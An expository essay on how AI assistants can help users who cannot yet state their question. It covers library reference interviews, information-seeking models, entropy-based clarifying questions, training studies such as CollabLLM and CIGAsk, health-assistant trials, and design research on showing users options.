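# How AI assistants should serve users who cannot yet state their question

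## What it means to have a need but no question yet

Some people come to an AI assistant with a need they cannot put into words, because they do not know the field or have not worked out what they are after. It is far from obvious how the assistant should help them. Librarians and designers of search systems have worked on much the same problem since the 1960s, and most of the vocabulary for discussing it comes from them.

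Suppose a user writes, "I want to get into photography. What should I get?" This request has at least three possible readings. She may want better pictures from the phone she already owns, or a camera to learn the craft on. Or she may want a hobby that gets her out among people, and photography happened to come to mind. An assistant with only this message to go on might give these readings probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The numbers are invented, but we can use them to compare possible replies arithmetically.

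If she has one of the three readings in mind, a reply based on the most likely one is right half the time, and she could tell the assistant which one she means. But she may not have any of them in mind yet. Then there is no fact for her to supply, and the 0.5 probability can only be a guess about what she would decide she wants after some thought. That decision may well depend on what the assistant does next.

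### Four levels of need

Taylor's often-cited 1968 paper, *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, describes four levels in how a need turns into a question. The visceral need is the actual but unexpressed need, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction and probably beyond words. Taylor writes that it "really is not a question yet". The conscious need is a mental description of an ill-defined area of indecision, and it tends to come out as a rambling, ambiguous statement when the person tries to explain it to a colleague. At the formalized level, the person can state the question in concrete, qualified terms. The compromised need is the question as the person finally puts it to the system, recast to suit what the system seems able to deliver, which in a library meant books, reports, drawings or tables.

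The photographer's visceral need might be a flatness about her weekends, or irritation at blurred pictures of her nephew. Her first sentence is near the conscious level. Her second, "What should I get?", is already at the compromised level. She has turned the need into a purchase, presumably because people and websites are good at recommending products. Nothing in her message suggests that she passed through the formalized level in between. This fits Taylor's account, which treated the levels as convenient points on a continuum. He noticed that people who do not know the librarian well tend to open with a specific request, even for a particular item. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned into work on a company's broad proposal about commercial aviation. Taylor therefore thought the librarian should work back from the compromised need towards the earlier ones.

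Taylor's four levels are a piece of reasoning, not a finding from his taped interviews of sixty to ninety minutes with librarians in specialist libraries. The abstract of *The process of asking questions* (Taylor, 1962) already lists all four, and Taylor's footnote to them in 1968 cites that article along with a 1961 manuscript by James Perry. In *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, an appraisal of the 1968 paper, Pikas (2007) counts the levels among the parts "not based on the actual research". Pikas adds that the paper gives too little detail about its participants and analysis for anyone to judge its methods. The interviews did yield a list of five kinds of information that librarians try to get from an inquirer, including the person's purpose. The levels are a good vocabulary, but they are not evidence that real people move through four stages, or of how many are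 still on the first or second when they come to a library desk or an assistant.

### Needs that nobody could specify

*ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) starts from the premise that information needs "are not in principle precisely specifiable". Taylor's scheme allows a more hopeful view, that enough patient conversation will always bring a need up to the formalized level. ASK stands for anomalous state of knowledge, a gap or flaw in what a person knows about a topic or situation. The person recognises the gap or flaw but cannot specify it well enough to say what would resolve it.

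Belkin and colleagues criticised the principle behind nearly all the search systems of the day, which they called best match. Given a request, a best-match system returns the text whose description most closely resembles it. This assumes that users can name everything that matters about their problem, since whatever they leave out cannot count towards the match. It also assumes that a request resembles the document that would satisfy it. Belkin and colleagues saw no reason to expect this, because a document sets out what its author knows, while a request comes from what its writer does not know. For example, the closest match to the photographer's message is a buying guide. A notice for a Sunday walking group whose members carry cameras might please her far more, but it shares hardly any words with her message.

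The phrase "in principle" is too strong for the argument. The same paper concedes that people can sometimes say precisely what information they need, and holds only that they usually cannot, which it calls obvious. Someone who wants a spare battery for a camera whose model they know has no real anomaly in their knowledge. A more defensible claim is that many needs, perhaps most of those that send people to a search service, are hard to specify at the moment of asking. The definition also covers only gaps that the person has noticed, so an anomalous state of knowledge begins at about Taylor's conscious level and excludes the vaguest needs.

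Belkin and colleagues proposed asking people to describe their problem instead of their need. A student who cannot say what information is missing from a thesis can usually talk about the thesis. They admitted that this idea was already familiar to reference librarians. The second part of *ASK for Information Retrieval* reports a design study of whether anyone could build a search system based on such descriptions. For one month the researchers approached everyone who came to the University of London's central service for computer searches of the literature. All of them agreed to take part, which gave 23 interviews, and four master's students at another university brought the total to 27. Before the search, each person answered one open question, which invited them to talk for a few minutes about their research, the problem that had led to the search and the sort of information they hoped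 for. Eight written requests from the service's files brought the number of problem statements to 35.

A program then turned each statement into a network of words. It dropped words of little significance, cut the rest down to their stems, and scored each pair of occurrences by how close together they fell:

score = 100 / (1 + r)

Here r is 1 for words side by side in a sentence, 2 for words elsewhere in the same sentence, and 3 for words in adjacent sentences of a paragraph. Words further apart scored nothing. For each pair of words, the program added up the scores. If the photographer said "weekend photography" once and mentioned weekends again in the next sentence, the link between the two words would score 50 + 25 = 75. The forty strongest links made up the map of that person's state of knowledge.

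The researchers sent the maps back to the 27 people they had interviewed and asked how well each map described the state of their knowledge at the time. Seventeen replied, and 30 per cent or fewer called the map bad. Belkin and colleagues found this encouraging, but they also listed flaws in the test. The questionnaire had allowed only yes or no answers where it should have offered a scale, and the cut-off at forty links had arbitrarily separated links of equal strength.

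Most importantly, the researchers judged that only two of the 35 people (about 6 per cent) had a state of knowledge for which best-match retrieval would be "intuitively appropriate". They did not check this by comparing search results, because the study never got as far as testing retrieval, or the dialogue between user and system that the design called for. People who take a thesis or a clinical problem to a specialist service are also a poor guide to how often users of a chat assistant have not worked out what they want. Cole et al. (2005) describe the two ASK papers as the most highly cited that their journal had ever published, although the papers report only a feasibility study. The study supports the more modest but still useful conclusion that people who could not have written a good query were able to talk about their problem, and most of those who replied did not reject the map that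 a crude program drew from what they said.

### Needs that change during the search

Taylor expected the need to shift while the person looks for an answer, as did Belkin and colleagues. Taylor had about twenty students keep an account of a search of their own choosing. One wanted to know how a certain amplifier worked inside a computer's memory unit, but had to change the question because the available sources did not contain enough to answer it. In *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, Bates (1989) centred a model of searching on a freer kind of change, one not forced by a lack of sources.

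In the classic model, a person has a need, writes a query, and receives the documents that match. Some systems used the person's reactions to the first results to improve the query, but they were still designed for a need that didn't change. Bates points out that a participant who read a few documents and then wanted something else would have violated the design of the experiment.

Bates describes two distinct departures from this model. In an evolving search, each new piece of information gives the searcher new ideas and therefore a new conception of the query. In berrypicking, the searcher gathers the answer in pieces, as one picks huckleberries scattered over the bushes, instead of receiving a single best set at the end. Berrypicking can happen even when the query stays the same, but Bates is interested in searches that do both.

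The photographer might begin by reading about cameras, learn that her phone can do most of what the cheap ones do, turn to articles about light, and find at the end of one a list of groups that go out photographing together. She keeps something from each step. By the end, the interpretation that started at 0.2 may be the correct one, and she could not have stated that need at the start because she did not have it yet. By then she may not need advice about the phone, though that advice may have helped her get there.

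The evidence for Bates's model is stronger for berrypicking, or gathering information by many routes, than for the claim that what people want changes as they search. Bates drew mostly on earlier studies of academics. In one survey of social scientists at universities, more than 87 per cent said that they found references through abstracting journals only occasionally, rarely or never; they relied far more on following up footnotes. This supports berrypicking, but it doesn't show that they wanted something different at the end from what they wanted at the start. Bates suggested that the model might extend to people outside universities, which is plausible, but the survey figures are not evidence for it.

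### Telling exploration from lookup

Researchers commonly divide search into lookup and exploratory search. Lookup is searching for a known item or a definite fact. Exploratory search is searching to learn or investigate when the searcher is unsure of the field, the route or the goal itself. The division owes much to Marchionini, who distinguished between looking up, learning and investigating. Learning takes several rounds of reading, comparing and asking. Investigating can take far longer and includes analysis, planning and looking for gaps in what is known. The photographer looks something up when she asks what the ISO setting does, learns when she reads about how photographers use light, and investigates when she plans a year's project on her own street. The activities overlap, and learning and investigating both involve a good deal of looking up.

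If the kinds of search leave different traces in behaviour, a system could detect that someone is exploring without asking. *Is Exploratory Search Different?* (Athukorala, Głowacka and colleagues, 2016) tested whether they do with 32 computer scientists, who searched a library of scientific papers through an interface much like Google Scholar. All had some background in machine learning, the subject of the tasks, but none worked in it. Each did six tasks, with up to fifteen minutes for each. The researchers sorted the tasks by whether the goal was precise or open-ended and by how complicated the path to it was. Two tasks were clearly exploration, two were clearly lookup, and two fell in between.

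| Task | Example | Type | Mean time on first query (seconds) | Mean time reading opened papers (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge acquisition | Learn about reinforcement learning for a new project | Clear exploration | 493 | 307 |
| Planning | Outline a talk on deep neural networks | Clear exploration | 241 | 133 |
| Comparison | Gather papers for an essay comparing supervised and unsupervised learning | Borderline exploration | 219 | 121 |
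| Question answering | Name three common sampling methods | Borderline lookup | 197 | 122 |
| Navigation | Find the article that first presented a well-known topic model | Clear lookup | 191 | 90 |
| Fact-finding | Give the definition of a term from the first article to propose it | Clear lookup | 116 | 51 |

The analysis left out two participants who had done poorly on more than one task. Among the rest, searches that were clearly exploratory began with shorter queries than those that were clearly lookup, often just the name of the topic. People also scrolled further down the results when exploring and took longer to finish. The two knowledge-acquisition times, the longest in the table, differ reliably from those of every lookup task, but the planning and comparison times do not. Eye-tracking, usable for fifteen participants, showed no difference in where people looked before their first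 click. One participant's explanation for the long reading fits Taylor's early levels. They said "I did not know how to [reformulate a] query", so they just read the documents.

Athukorala and colleagues then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories, on behaviour a system could observe during a search. It distinguished exploratory searches from lookups with 85 per cent accuracy on the four clear tasks, where chance would give 50 per cent. Accuracy fell to 60.3 per cent when the two borderline tasks were included, but rose to 75.6 per cent when the researchers relabelled the question-answering task as exploratory. A request to name three sampling methods looks like a lookup and has a checkable answer, yet people unfamiliar with the subject started by reading about sampling and kept searching afterwards to verify what they had found. "What should I get?" also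 looks like a lookup, but the person asking may need to explore first.

Designers of AI assistants should apply this experiment with care, because the researchers gave the participants their goals. Someone told to learn all she can about reinforcement learning has an open-ended task, but unlike the photographer, she hasn't had to work out what she wants. Many of the signals also don't carry over, because a chat window has no list of forty results to scroll through. A short first query might still be a signal in some form, but the photographer's ten words, which end with a direct question, would hardly show that she is still working out what she wants.

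There is also little consensus on what exploratory search means, according to *Searching the literature* (Soufan et al., 2022). The paper reports that many researchers study it through literature reviews, which other writers regard as a formal, well-defined process with a clear goal. *Characterising exploratory search tasks*, based on repeated surveys in healthcare, artificial intelligence and integrated circuits, identifies 16 separate attributes of these tasks. People can explore with a clear purpose, and even someone without one may buy the first camera in the list instead of exploring. Exploratory search describes behaviour, so we need a separate term for whether people have worked out what they want.

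### Three kinds of unclear request

An ambiguous request has two or more possible meanings, and the user has one of them in mind. Suppose the photographer had written, "Can you suggest a good film for someone getting into photography?" She could mean camera film or a movie about photographers. She knows which she means and could clarify it in a word.

An underspecified request leaves out details that the assistant needs. "Which camera should I buy to learn on?" has only one sensible meaning, but the answer depends on the user's budget and how much she is willing to carry. She could give her budget at once, but she could not give other details, such as the sensor size she requires, because she has never heard of sensors. The assistant can often make up for this ignorance of the field by asking what she means to photograph and working out the sensor size from her answer. She still knows exactly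 what she wants, which is to learn the craft on a camera of her own.

An unformed need is one whose details the user has not yet worked out, so no question could simply draw them out. In the original message, for example, a woman feels that photography might be good for her but has not got any further. If the assistant asks whether she wants better phone pictures, a craft to learn or other people's company, she may say that she does not know. She may also pick one to be helpful, and the assistant would have trouble telling whether she had wanted it all along.

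An unformed need is a condition of the person, whereas ambiguity and underspecification are properties of the request that a careful reader can often find in the text. The same ten words could come from someone who settled on a camera last week and was typing in a hurry. Her message would be merely underspecified, and one good question would clear it up. An unformed need will also nearly always produce an underspecified request, because the user cannot include what she has not decided. An assistant, or someone testing one, can therefore easily mistake every gap in a request for information that the user is holding back. For the woman who has not decided, the three probabilities are no longer odds on a hidden answer, because she doesn't have one yet, and a method that relies on uncovering it will not work.

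An assistant can respond to her message in four ways, or combine them. It can ask a clarifying question, which is any question asked to serve the request better, such as what she pictures herself doing with photography in six months. It can show her an option set, which is several different answers side by side for her to react to, such as a plan for the phone, a beginner's camera and a Sunday group. It can give a committed answer based on its best guess, preferably stating the guess: "I'm assuming you want better pictures from the phone you have." Or it can help her explore, so that she learns enough about photography to find out what she wants from it.

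## The case for asking the user questions first

The case for asking the photographer questions before recommending anything starts with how little her first message reveals about what she wants. If the assistant wrongly guesses that she wants better phone pictures, she may spend an evening with a guide to lighting before she notices that she wanted company. Answering a question would have taken her a few seconds, though how worthwhile that is depends on how much harm a wrong guess would do.

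The librarians Taylor interviewed had little faith in first requests like the one for *Aviation Week*, and it was a truism among them that "inquirers seldom ask at first for what they want". Taylor also noticed, before Belkin and colleagues did, that people who cannot define what they want can often discuss why they need it. If so, a question might help even someone with an unformed need, provided it is about her life rather than cameras.

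Medicine offers a rough measure of how much information is lost between a person and an assistant. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier evaluation in which the accuracy of AI diagnosis fell from 94.5 per cent when the models read clinical cases directly to 34.5 per cent when laypeople relayed the details. It attributes most of the drop to incomplete or garbled information. The people who leave out the most may also be the ones who most need help. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a study of training with simulated users, describes them as often having the least technical experience, though it offers this as motivation rather than as a finding. If so, an assistant that never asks questions will serve its experienced users best.

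### The reference interview

Librarians use the term "reference interview" for the conversation in which they find out what someone needs. Friends pick up each other's interests from stray remarks over months, as Taylor points out, but a librarian has to reach a similar understanding within minutes, so the conversation needs direction and structure. The librarian listens for five kinds of information, which Taylor calls "filters".

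The librarian usually begins by finding out what the subject is. One librarian needed several exchanges to learn that a man asking about "contact terminals" meant wrapped terminals, not soldered or spring ones. An assistant could ask the photographer whether she wants to take new pictures or improve the ones she has. While working out the subject, the librarian might also pause to run a short search and return to ask, "Is this what you mean?", so the interview could include showing the person something.

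Taylor considers the person's objective "probably the most critical" filter because it can change the whole inquiry. Asking "What made you think of photography?" might be enough to tell which of the three readings is right. If the photographer answers that her nephew never keeps still, she probably wants better pictures of him. If she answers that she has hardly left the house since moving to a new city, a buying guide would not address her reason for asking.

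The person's background and existing knowledge matter too. Librarians in specialist libraries often knew their clients, but an assistant may have to ask whether the photographer has ever used a camera other than a phone. It may also need to check whether she is asking for herself. One of the librarians described researchers who had been sent to the desk by a vice president and did not know what the information was for.

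Next, a librarian has to translate the request into the terms the library uses to arrange its collection, and asks for any clue that might help, such as a half-remembered conference volume. Camera reviews discuss sensor sizes and focal lengths, which mean nothing to the photographer. But she could probably name a picture she admires, and the assistant could work from that, as a librarian works from a paper when someone wants more like it.

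Finally, people arrive with some idea of what the answer will look like. The photographer probably expects the name of a product. The assistant could test that by asking, "Do you want one thing to buy this weekend, or a few things to try over the next month?" Taylor observed that the conversation itself can change what people will accept. Someone who needs an answer in thirty minutes, though, has no time for many questions.

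An assistant shouldn't ask her about all five filters one by one, because a single remark can answer several. The filters are also only what experienced professionals believed they needed to know. Taylor wrote that quantitative data on the process was "non-existent", and nobody had compared people who got an interview with people who did not. The librarians in the study also served highly motivated specialists who had some idea of what would count as an answer.

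### Open, closed and neutral questions

The wording of a question affects what the answer can reveal. A closed question, such as "Do you want better pictures from your phone?", offers a fixed choice, often yes or no. An open question lets the person answer in their own words. *Are We Getting Warmer?* (Radford and Connaway, 2007), a handout on how librarians clarify questions in online chat, gives the example "How are you hoping to use this information?"

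Closed questions include the librarian's own guesses about what the person needs. Le Moyne College Library's training guide, *Reference Interview*, warns against telling people what their questions ought to be, and gives "Do you need this for a school report?" as a closed question that can go wrong. Asking the photographer whether she wants a compact camera or one with interchangeable lenses assumes that she wants a camera.

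An open question can make the same mistake. "What kind of photography interests you?" allows any answer, but assumes that she has a kind in mind. Dervin and Dewdney (1986), in *Neutral questioning*, proposed a narrower technique, which they distinguished from open questions in general. A neutral question seeks the person's situation, the gap they face or the use they expect to make of the answer. For the photographer, these might be:

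- **Situation:** "What was going on when you thought of taking up photography?"
- **Gap:** "What are you unsure about at the moment?"
- **Use:** "If this goes well, what will you be doing with it in six months?"

She could reply to each of these without knowing anything about cameras. Practitioners do not always make the distinction; Le Moyne College Library, for example, uses "open" and "neutral" as synonyms.

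Neutral questions also avoid a problem with asking users about their motives. Librarians are often told not to ask, without context, "Why do you want this information?" According to *Asking Why Questions in the Reference Interview*, "why" is ambiguous and can provoke unproductive or even hostile answers, presumably because it can sound like a demand for justification. The article recommends either asking neutral questions or putting the question in context. An assistant might say, "The best starting point depends on what you'd like to get out of it. What are you hoping for?"

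A good question may also need to broaden the request. *Clarifying Ambiguities* (2025) points out that research on clarification has concentrated on narrowing. Tang, Soulier and Guigue instruct a language model to consider both narrowing and broadening before it writes its questions. Given the query "mirror effect in small room", it can ask about mirror placement, but also whether the user wants tips on small-room design in general. A broader question for the photographer would be "Are you looking for a new hobby, and is photography one idea among several?"

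### How much an answer is worth in bits

If an assistant has a list of readings with probabilities, it can calculate in advance how much a question should tell it. The usual measure of its uncertainty is Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each reading, and entropy is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely possibilities. The photographer's three readings, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, have an entropy of 0.500 + 0.521 + 0.464 = 1.485 bits. A question's expected information gain is the entropy before it is asked minus the expected entropy after the answer.

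Suppose the assistant asks, "Is this about getting better pictures from your phone?" There is a 50% chance the answer is yes, which leaves no uncertainty. If it is no, the craft and the company have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, with an entropy of 0.971 bits. The expected entropy after the answer is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.971 = 0.485 bits, so the answer provides an average of 1.485 − 0.485 = 1 bit of information.

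This assumes that everyone can answer. Suppose instead that 60 per cent of users cannot, whatever their reading. Their "I don't know" tells the assistant nothing about which reading is right, so for them the entropy stays at 1.485. The expected entropy is now 0.6 × 1.485 + 0.4 × 0.485 = 1.085, and the gain falls to 0.4 bits. The same sums for other questions give:

| Question | Gain if everyone can answer (bits) | Gain if 60% cannot (bits) |
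|---|---|---|
| Is it about better phone pictures? | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Is it about learning the craft? | 0.881 | 0.353 |
| Is it about meeting people? | 0.722 | 0.289 |
| Which of the three is it? | 1.485 | 0.594 |

A simple question that everyone can answer may therefore be more useful than a more detailed one that most people cannot. If all users know whether they want to meet people, asking them gains 0.722 bits of information, compared with 0.594 bits from a three-way question that 60 per cent of users cannot answer. *PassiveQA* (2026) similarly defines a good question as one that asks about a missing detail that is necessary and that the user is likely to know.

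Several recent systems choose questions this way. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) keeps a weighted list of hypotheses and picks the unasked yes-or-no question with the largest expected drop in entropy. For dietary safety, it can ask about a whole family of conditions at once, which may rule out several hypotheses. An open-ended request does not come with a list of hypotheses, so *CLAIM* (2026) has several language models answer the request, groups the answers by meaning and measures the entropy across the groups. It then repeats the process with a simulated reply to each candidate question and picks the question that reduces entropy most.

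These calculations only cover readings that the assistant has thought of. If the photographer is looking for a present for her nephew, a neutral question might bring that out, but the formula doesn't count that benefit. Simulated users can also be clearer about what they want than real ones. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the simulated user always has a definite meaning in its request and labels a question irrelevant if its background information doesn't answer it. If the photographer picked a reading just to be helpful, the assistant's entropy would still fall.

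### Training a model to ask

Developers commonly train assistants on judgements of single replies. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) argues that this discourages questions, because a question does not immediately give the user what they want. In one of its examples, the user wants code that splits a text file into words. The untrained model assumes that the user also wants the text in lower case and the common words removed. A judge rated that reply more helpful than one that asked about such choices first, although the conversation that followed it ended in faulty code.

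Wu and colleagues instead reward a reply for what happens afterwards. A user simulator, in this case GPT-4o-mini playing a user with a goal, continues the conversation from each candidate reply. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

score = success at the task + judged interactivity − penalty for length

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and compared it with the untrained model, both with and without a prompt encouraging it to ask questions. They measured success by how well the final product matched a reference answer. Looking two turns ahead gave a good balance between results and the amount of computation. The last column shows the version they trained online with direct preference optimisation.

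| Task and measure | Untrained | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a document: similarity to the target (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Writing code: passes tests (%) | 9.3 | 11.0 | 13.0 |
| Solving maths problems: correct (%) | 11.0 | 12.5 | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues summarise these results as an average improvement of 18.5 per cent over the best baseline. That figure is relative, and the absolute gains over the prompted model are 1.8, 2 and 4 points. Interactivity rose by 46.3 per cent, but a language model judged it, and the training had rewarded that same quality.

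The study with people is more persuasive. Each of 201 online workers wrote a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with one of the three assistants, without knowing which. They first answered a few short questions about the topic, so that they would begin with only a rough idea. Compared with the untrained model, CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6 per cent and cut the time spent by 10.4 per cent. Compared with the prompted model, it cut the time by 15.6 per cent. One person said that the prompted model "asked me the same questions over and over". Another praised CollabLLM for "making you think of things you never thought of", which comes close to helping users work out what they need.

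The training made the model more likely to ask for clarification, even when the question was already clear. On a separate test with questions labelled as ambiguous or clear, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 52.84 per cent of the ambiguous questions, compared with 15.44 per cent for GPT-4o. But it directly answered only 72.32 per cent of the clear ones, compared with 95.60 per cent for GPT-4o.

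Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, tackle this with CIGAsk, which adds separate rewards for how and when to ask to the usual reward for a correct final answer. The reward for how to ask depends on the user's reply. A frozen copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct answer with the reply and again without it:

reward for a question = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

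This is close to the information gain worked out above, but for a single conversation. If the photographer wants to learn the craft and says no to the question about phone pictures, the probability of the right reading doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, which is a gain of one bit. CIGAsk freezes the scoring model so that the standard doesn't shift as the model under training changes.

The reward for when to ask depends on whether a request is labeled ambiguous or clear. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for not asking about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for answering a clear request directly. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, with GPT-4o as a simulated user who knew the true intent. Their main test has 1,952 questions about financial tables, such as a request for an amount with no year given. The answer score,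 from 0 to 1, measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Method | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous (%) | Asks when clear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 0.312 | 0 | 0 |
| Always asks first | 0.177 | 100 | 100 |
| Prompted to choose | 0.481 | 32.9 | 41.0 |
| Trained on example conversations only | 0.581 | 0 | 0 |
| CIGAsk | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| CIGAsk without the reward for how | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
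| CIGAsk without the reward for when | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |

Always asking scored worse than never asking, so the case for questions depends on asking good ones. In one example, a prompted model asked, "Could you provide more context?" The simulated user repeated the request, and the model gave a wrong total. CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and got the figure right. A model trained without the reward for when to ask asked less often and less well, sometimes answering its own question.

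CIGAsk still asks too often. Only about 16 per cent of the questions in this collection are ambiguous. If the test set has the same mix, roughly three in five of the requests on which CIGAsk asks a question were already clear. It asked less often on general-knowledge questions from outside its training, on about 5.6 per cent of one set and 9.4 per cent of another. Its training also depends on a correct answer fixed in advance, which does not exist when the user's need is still unformed.

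*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) starts from the value of information, which is how much the best available result improves once the assistant has the user's answer. This value need not track how many bits of information the answer carries. For example, if someone wants a picture of a family at breakfast, the assistant could ask about the food or the wood of the table. The wood matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue.

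To turn this into a training signal, the researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, split each into separate details and hid up to fifteen details per description. A language model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, questioned a simulated user who knew the full description but volunteered nothing. The assistant then wrote a description of the picture, and its reward was the share of the hidden details that its description included.

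With one question for each hidden detail and a patient simulated user, the trained model recovered 78.2 per cent of the details, compared with 27.7 per cent for the untrained model. Training had not simply made the model better at guessing, because without any questions the untrained model recovered 14.8 per cent and the trained model 13.6 per cent. When the trained model could choose how many questions to ask, it tended to stop too early and recovered less.

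They then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each round, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image like it and answered up to fifteen questions, stopping whenever they wished. Participants answered an average of 2.81 questions per round with the trained assistant and 4.90 with the untrained one, and rounds took 440 seconds instead of 534. The questions brought the generated image closer to the photograph by 0.0160 with the trained assistant and 0.0085 with the untrained one, on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1. The difference is reliable but small, and the study did not check whether participants could see it. The trained assistant's questions were about 21 words longer, so participants read and wrote more overall despite answering fewer questions.

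The participants could look at the photograph throughout and still left out details that they gave when asked. This supports the claim that first requests are incomplete even when people know exactly what they want. But Pranav M R and colleagues acknowledge that real users may have uncertain or changing preferences, a difficulty that participants with a photograph on the screen did not face.

### Questions about people's own health

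Google researchers tested questions on people who brought their own concerns. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies with 163 participants in all. In the first, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two prototypes. One gave possible causes immediately and then asked questions, while the other only asked questions for at least four turns. Eight of the ten preferred the second prototype, and one participant said it felt more like talking to a doctor.

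The second study, with eleven people and a wider range of health questions, went less smoothly. Six preferred the assistant that sought context, three preferred the ordinary one and one had no preference. Only one of ten directly answered any of the context-seeking assistant's questions. Its replies were long and sometimes had questions in the middle, so people missed the questions or took them as rhetorical. In the third study, twelve people compared two layouts. Six preferred the questions and answer in separate columns, and four preferred a single column.

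The result was Wayfinding AI, a version of Google's Gemini model. It asks up to three questions at each turn and also gives its best answer so far (Schaekermann and Sayres, 2025, *Towards better health conversations*), so people do not have to wait for one. The fourth study compared it with Gemini 2.5 Flash without the extra training. Each of 130 people used both, in random order and without knowing which was which, for at least three minutes on a health question of their own. They rated their satisfaction with each on six points, then compared the two directly.

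Wayfinding AI asked clarifying questions in 87.7 per cent of its first replies, compared with 8.0 per cent for the ordinary assistant. Participants were more satisfied with its helpfulness, the relevance of its questions, its tailoring, its understanding of their goal and its efficiency. Satisfaction with ease of use did not reliably differ. When participants compared the two assistants directly, they preferred Wayfinding AI on all of these points except efficiency and ease of use. They were neutral on efficiency and on which assistant they would choose next time. Conversations with Wayfinding AI averaged 4.51 turns, compared with 3.69 for the ordinary assistant, and the difference came from people trying to explain symptoms (4.96 against 3.29). Because Wayfinding AI also had the two-column layout, the study cannot show how much of the preference was due to the questions.

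People may like an assistant's questions without getting better answers from them. Breda and colleagues measured accuracy in their much larger study. They randomly assigned 13,917 users of a fitness app to one of five assistants, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One assistant let the user lead, two worked from the standard questions that medical students learn, and two chose their own questions. When participants later reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers checked whether it was among the assistant's top five suggestions.

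The four assistants that interviewed the user were on average 27.57 per cent more accurate than the user-led assistant. The two that asked standard questions reached 77.51 per cent accuracy and the two that chose their own reached 72.07 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In this setting, asking questions seems to have mattered more than choosing each one cleverly. One of the four gave a provisional diagnosis at every turn and still beat the user-led assistant, so an assistant can ask questions without withholding an answer.

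The questions often sought details that people knew but had not volunteered. Breda and Sunshine (2026), in a shorter account of *SymptomAI*, note that some participants may have been describing a chronic illness they had lived with for years. Sayres and colleagues print a conversation in which a man of 40 knows his recent platelet counts and what medicine he takes, but asks only for the normal range of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. The assistant asks about his latest count, his symptoms, and any conditions or medicines. He gives the count, 642,000. Three messages later he mentions that he takes hydroxyurea, a drug that lowers the count, and then that his count was 425,000 at his last appointment with a blood specialist. The assistant concludes that the count is rising, and he has to explain that it has fallen from 642,000 to 425,000.

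## The case for showing the user several options

People can often recognise what they want before they can describe it, so an assistant should show them different possibilities and let them react. The man with the platelet count could answer the assistant's questions because he already knew his results, but the photographer may have no such facts to give. If the assistant asks what she pictures herself doing in six months, she may only be able to say that she isn't sure. But if it shows her a week of photo exercises to do on her phone, a plan for learning on a second-hand camera and a group that walks round the city on Sundays, she may see at once that she doesn't want the camera and would like to hear more about the group.

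Showing options also takes little time from people who do know what they want. Someone who settled on a camera last week can skip the other two plans and go straight to the camera plan. Even a user who rejects all three helps the assistant, because it is easier to say "none of these, they all take too much time" than to describe the right answer.

### Problems and solutions that develop together

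Design research has long explored the idea that people find out what they want by looking at possible answers. Schön (1992), in *Designing as reflective conversation with the materials of a design situation*, describes Petra, a first-year architecture student designing a school. She had drawn six classrooms, judged them "too small in scale to do much with", and regrouped them into three L shapes. After drawing these, she saw that they also put neighbouring year groups side by side, which she had wanted for educational reasons anyway, and created a space that felt like a home base. Schön calls this seeing, moving and seeing again. Petra's intention was incomplete when she started, and in his account the drawing helped form it.

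Schön borrows the architect Christopher Alexander's point that designers must be able to recognise when something doesn't fit, but need not be able to state the rule they are judging by. In *Design as a Reflective Conversation with the Situation*, Schön's longer account of Petra's session with her teacher, Petra likewise says that you can look at a shape and know it is wrong, but "it's very hard to get down to the reason".

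Dorst and Cross (2001), in *Creativity in the design process*, saw something similar in a larger group. They asked nine industrial designers, each with at least five years' experience, to think aloud while spending two and a half hours designing a litter system for a new Dutch train. One designer considered replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, then learned that the train's toilets already emptied onto the rails. This shocked him, and he added the toilets to the problem he was trying to solve. Independent judges rated his design the most creative of the nine. Dorst and Cross conclude that creative designers develop the problem and the solution together, rather than settling the problem first. Each partial solution changes their view of the problem, until the problem and solution match.

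Designers are an imperfect model for the photographer because they start with a brief and make the possibilities themselves, whereas she would only read what an assistant had made. The idea of co-evolution is also loose. *The Evolution of “Co-evolution” (Part I)*, a literature review, found that researchers use the term for a range of distinct concepts. But *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design*, a study of design teams, found that episodes of co-evolution occurred regularly and that the team leader often started them. One person can therefore change how others see a problem, which is closer to what an assistant would do. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DISCOVERLLM*, have since used the idea to train assistants.

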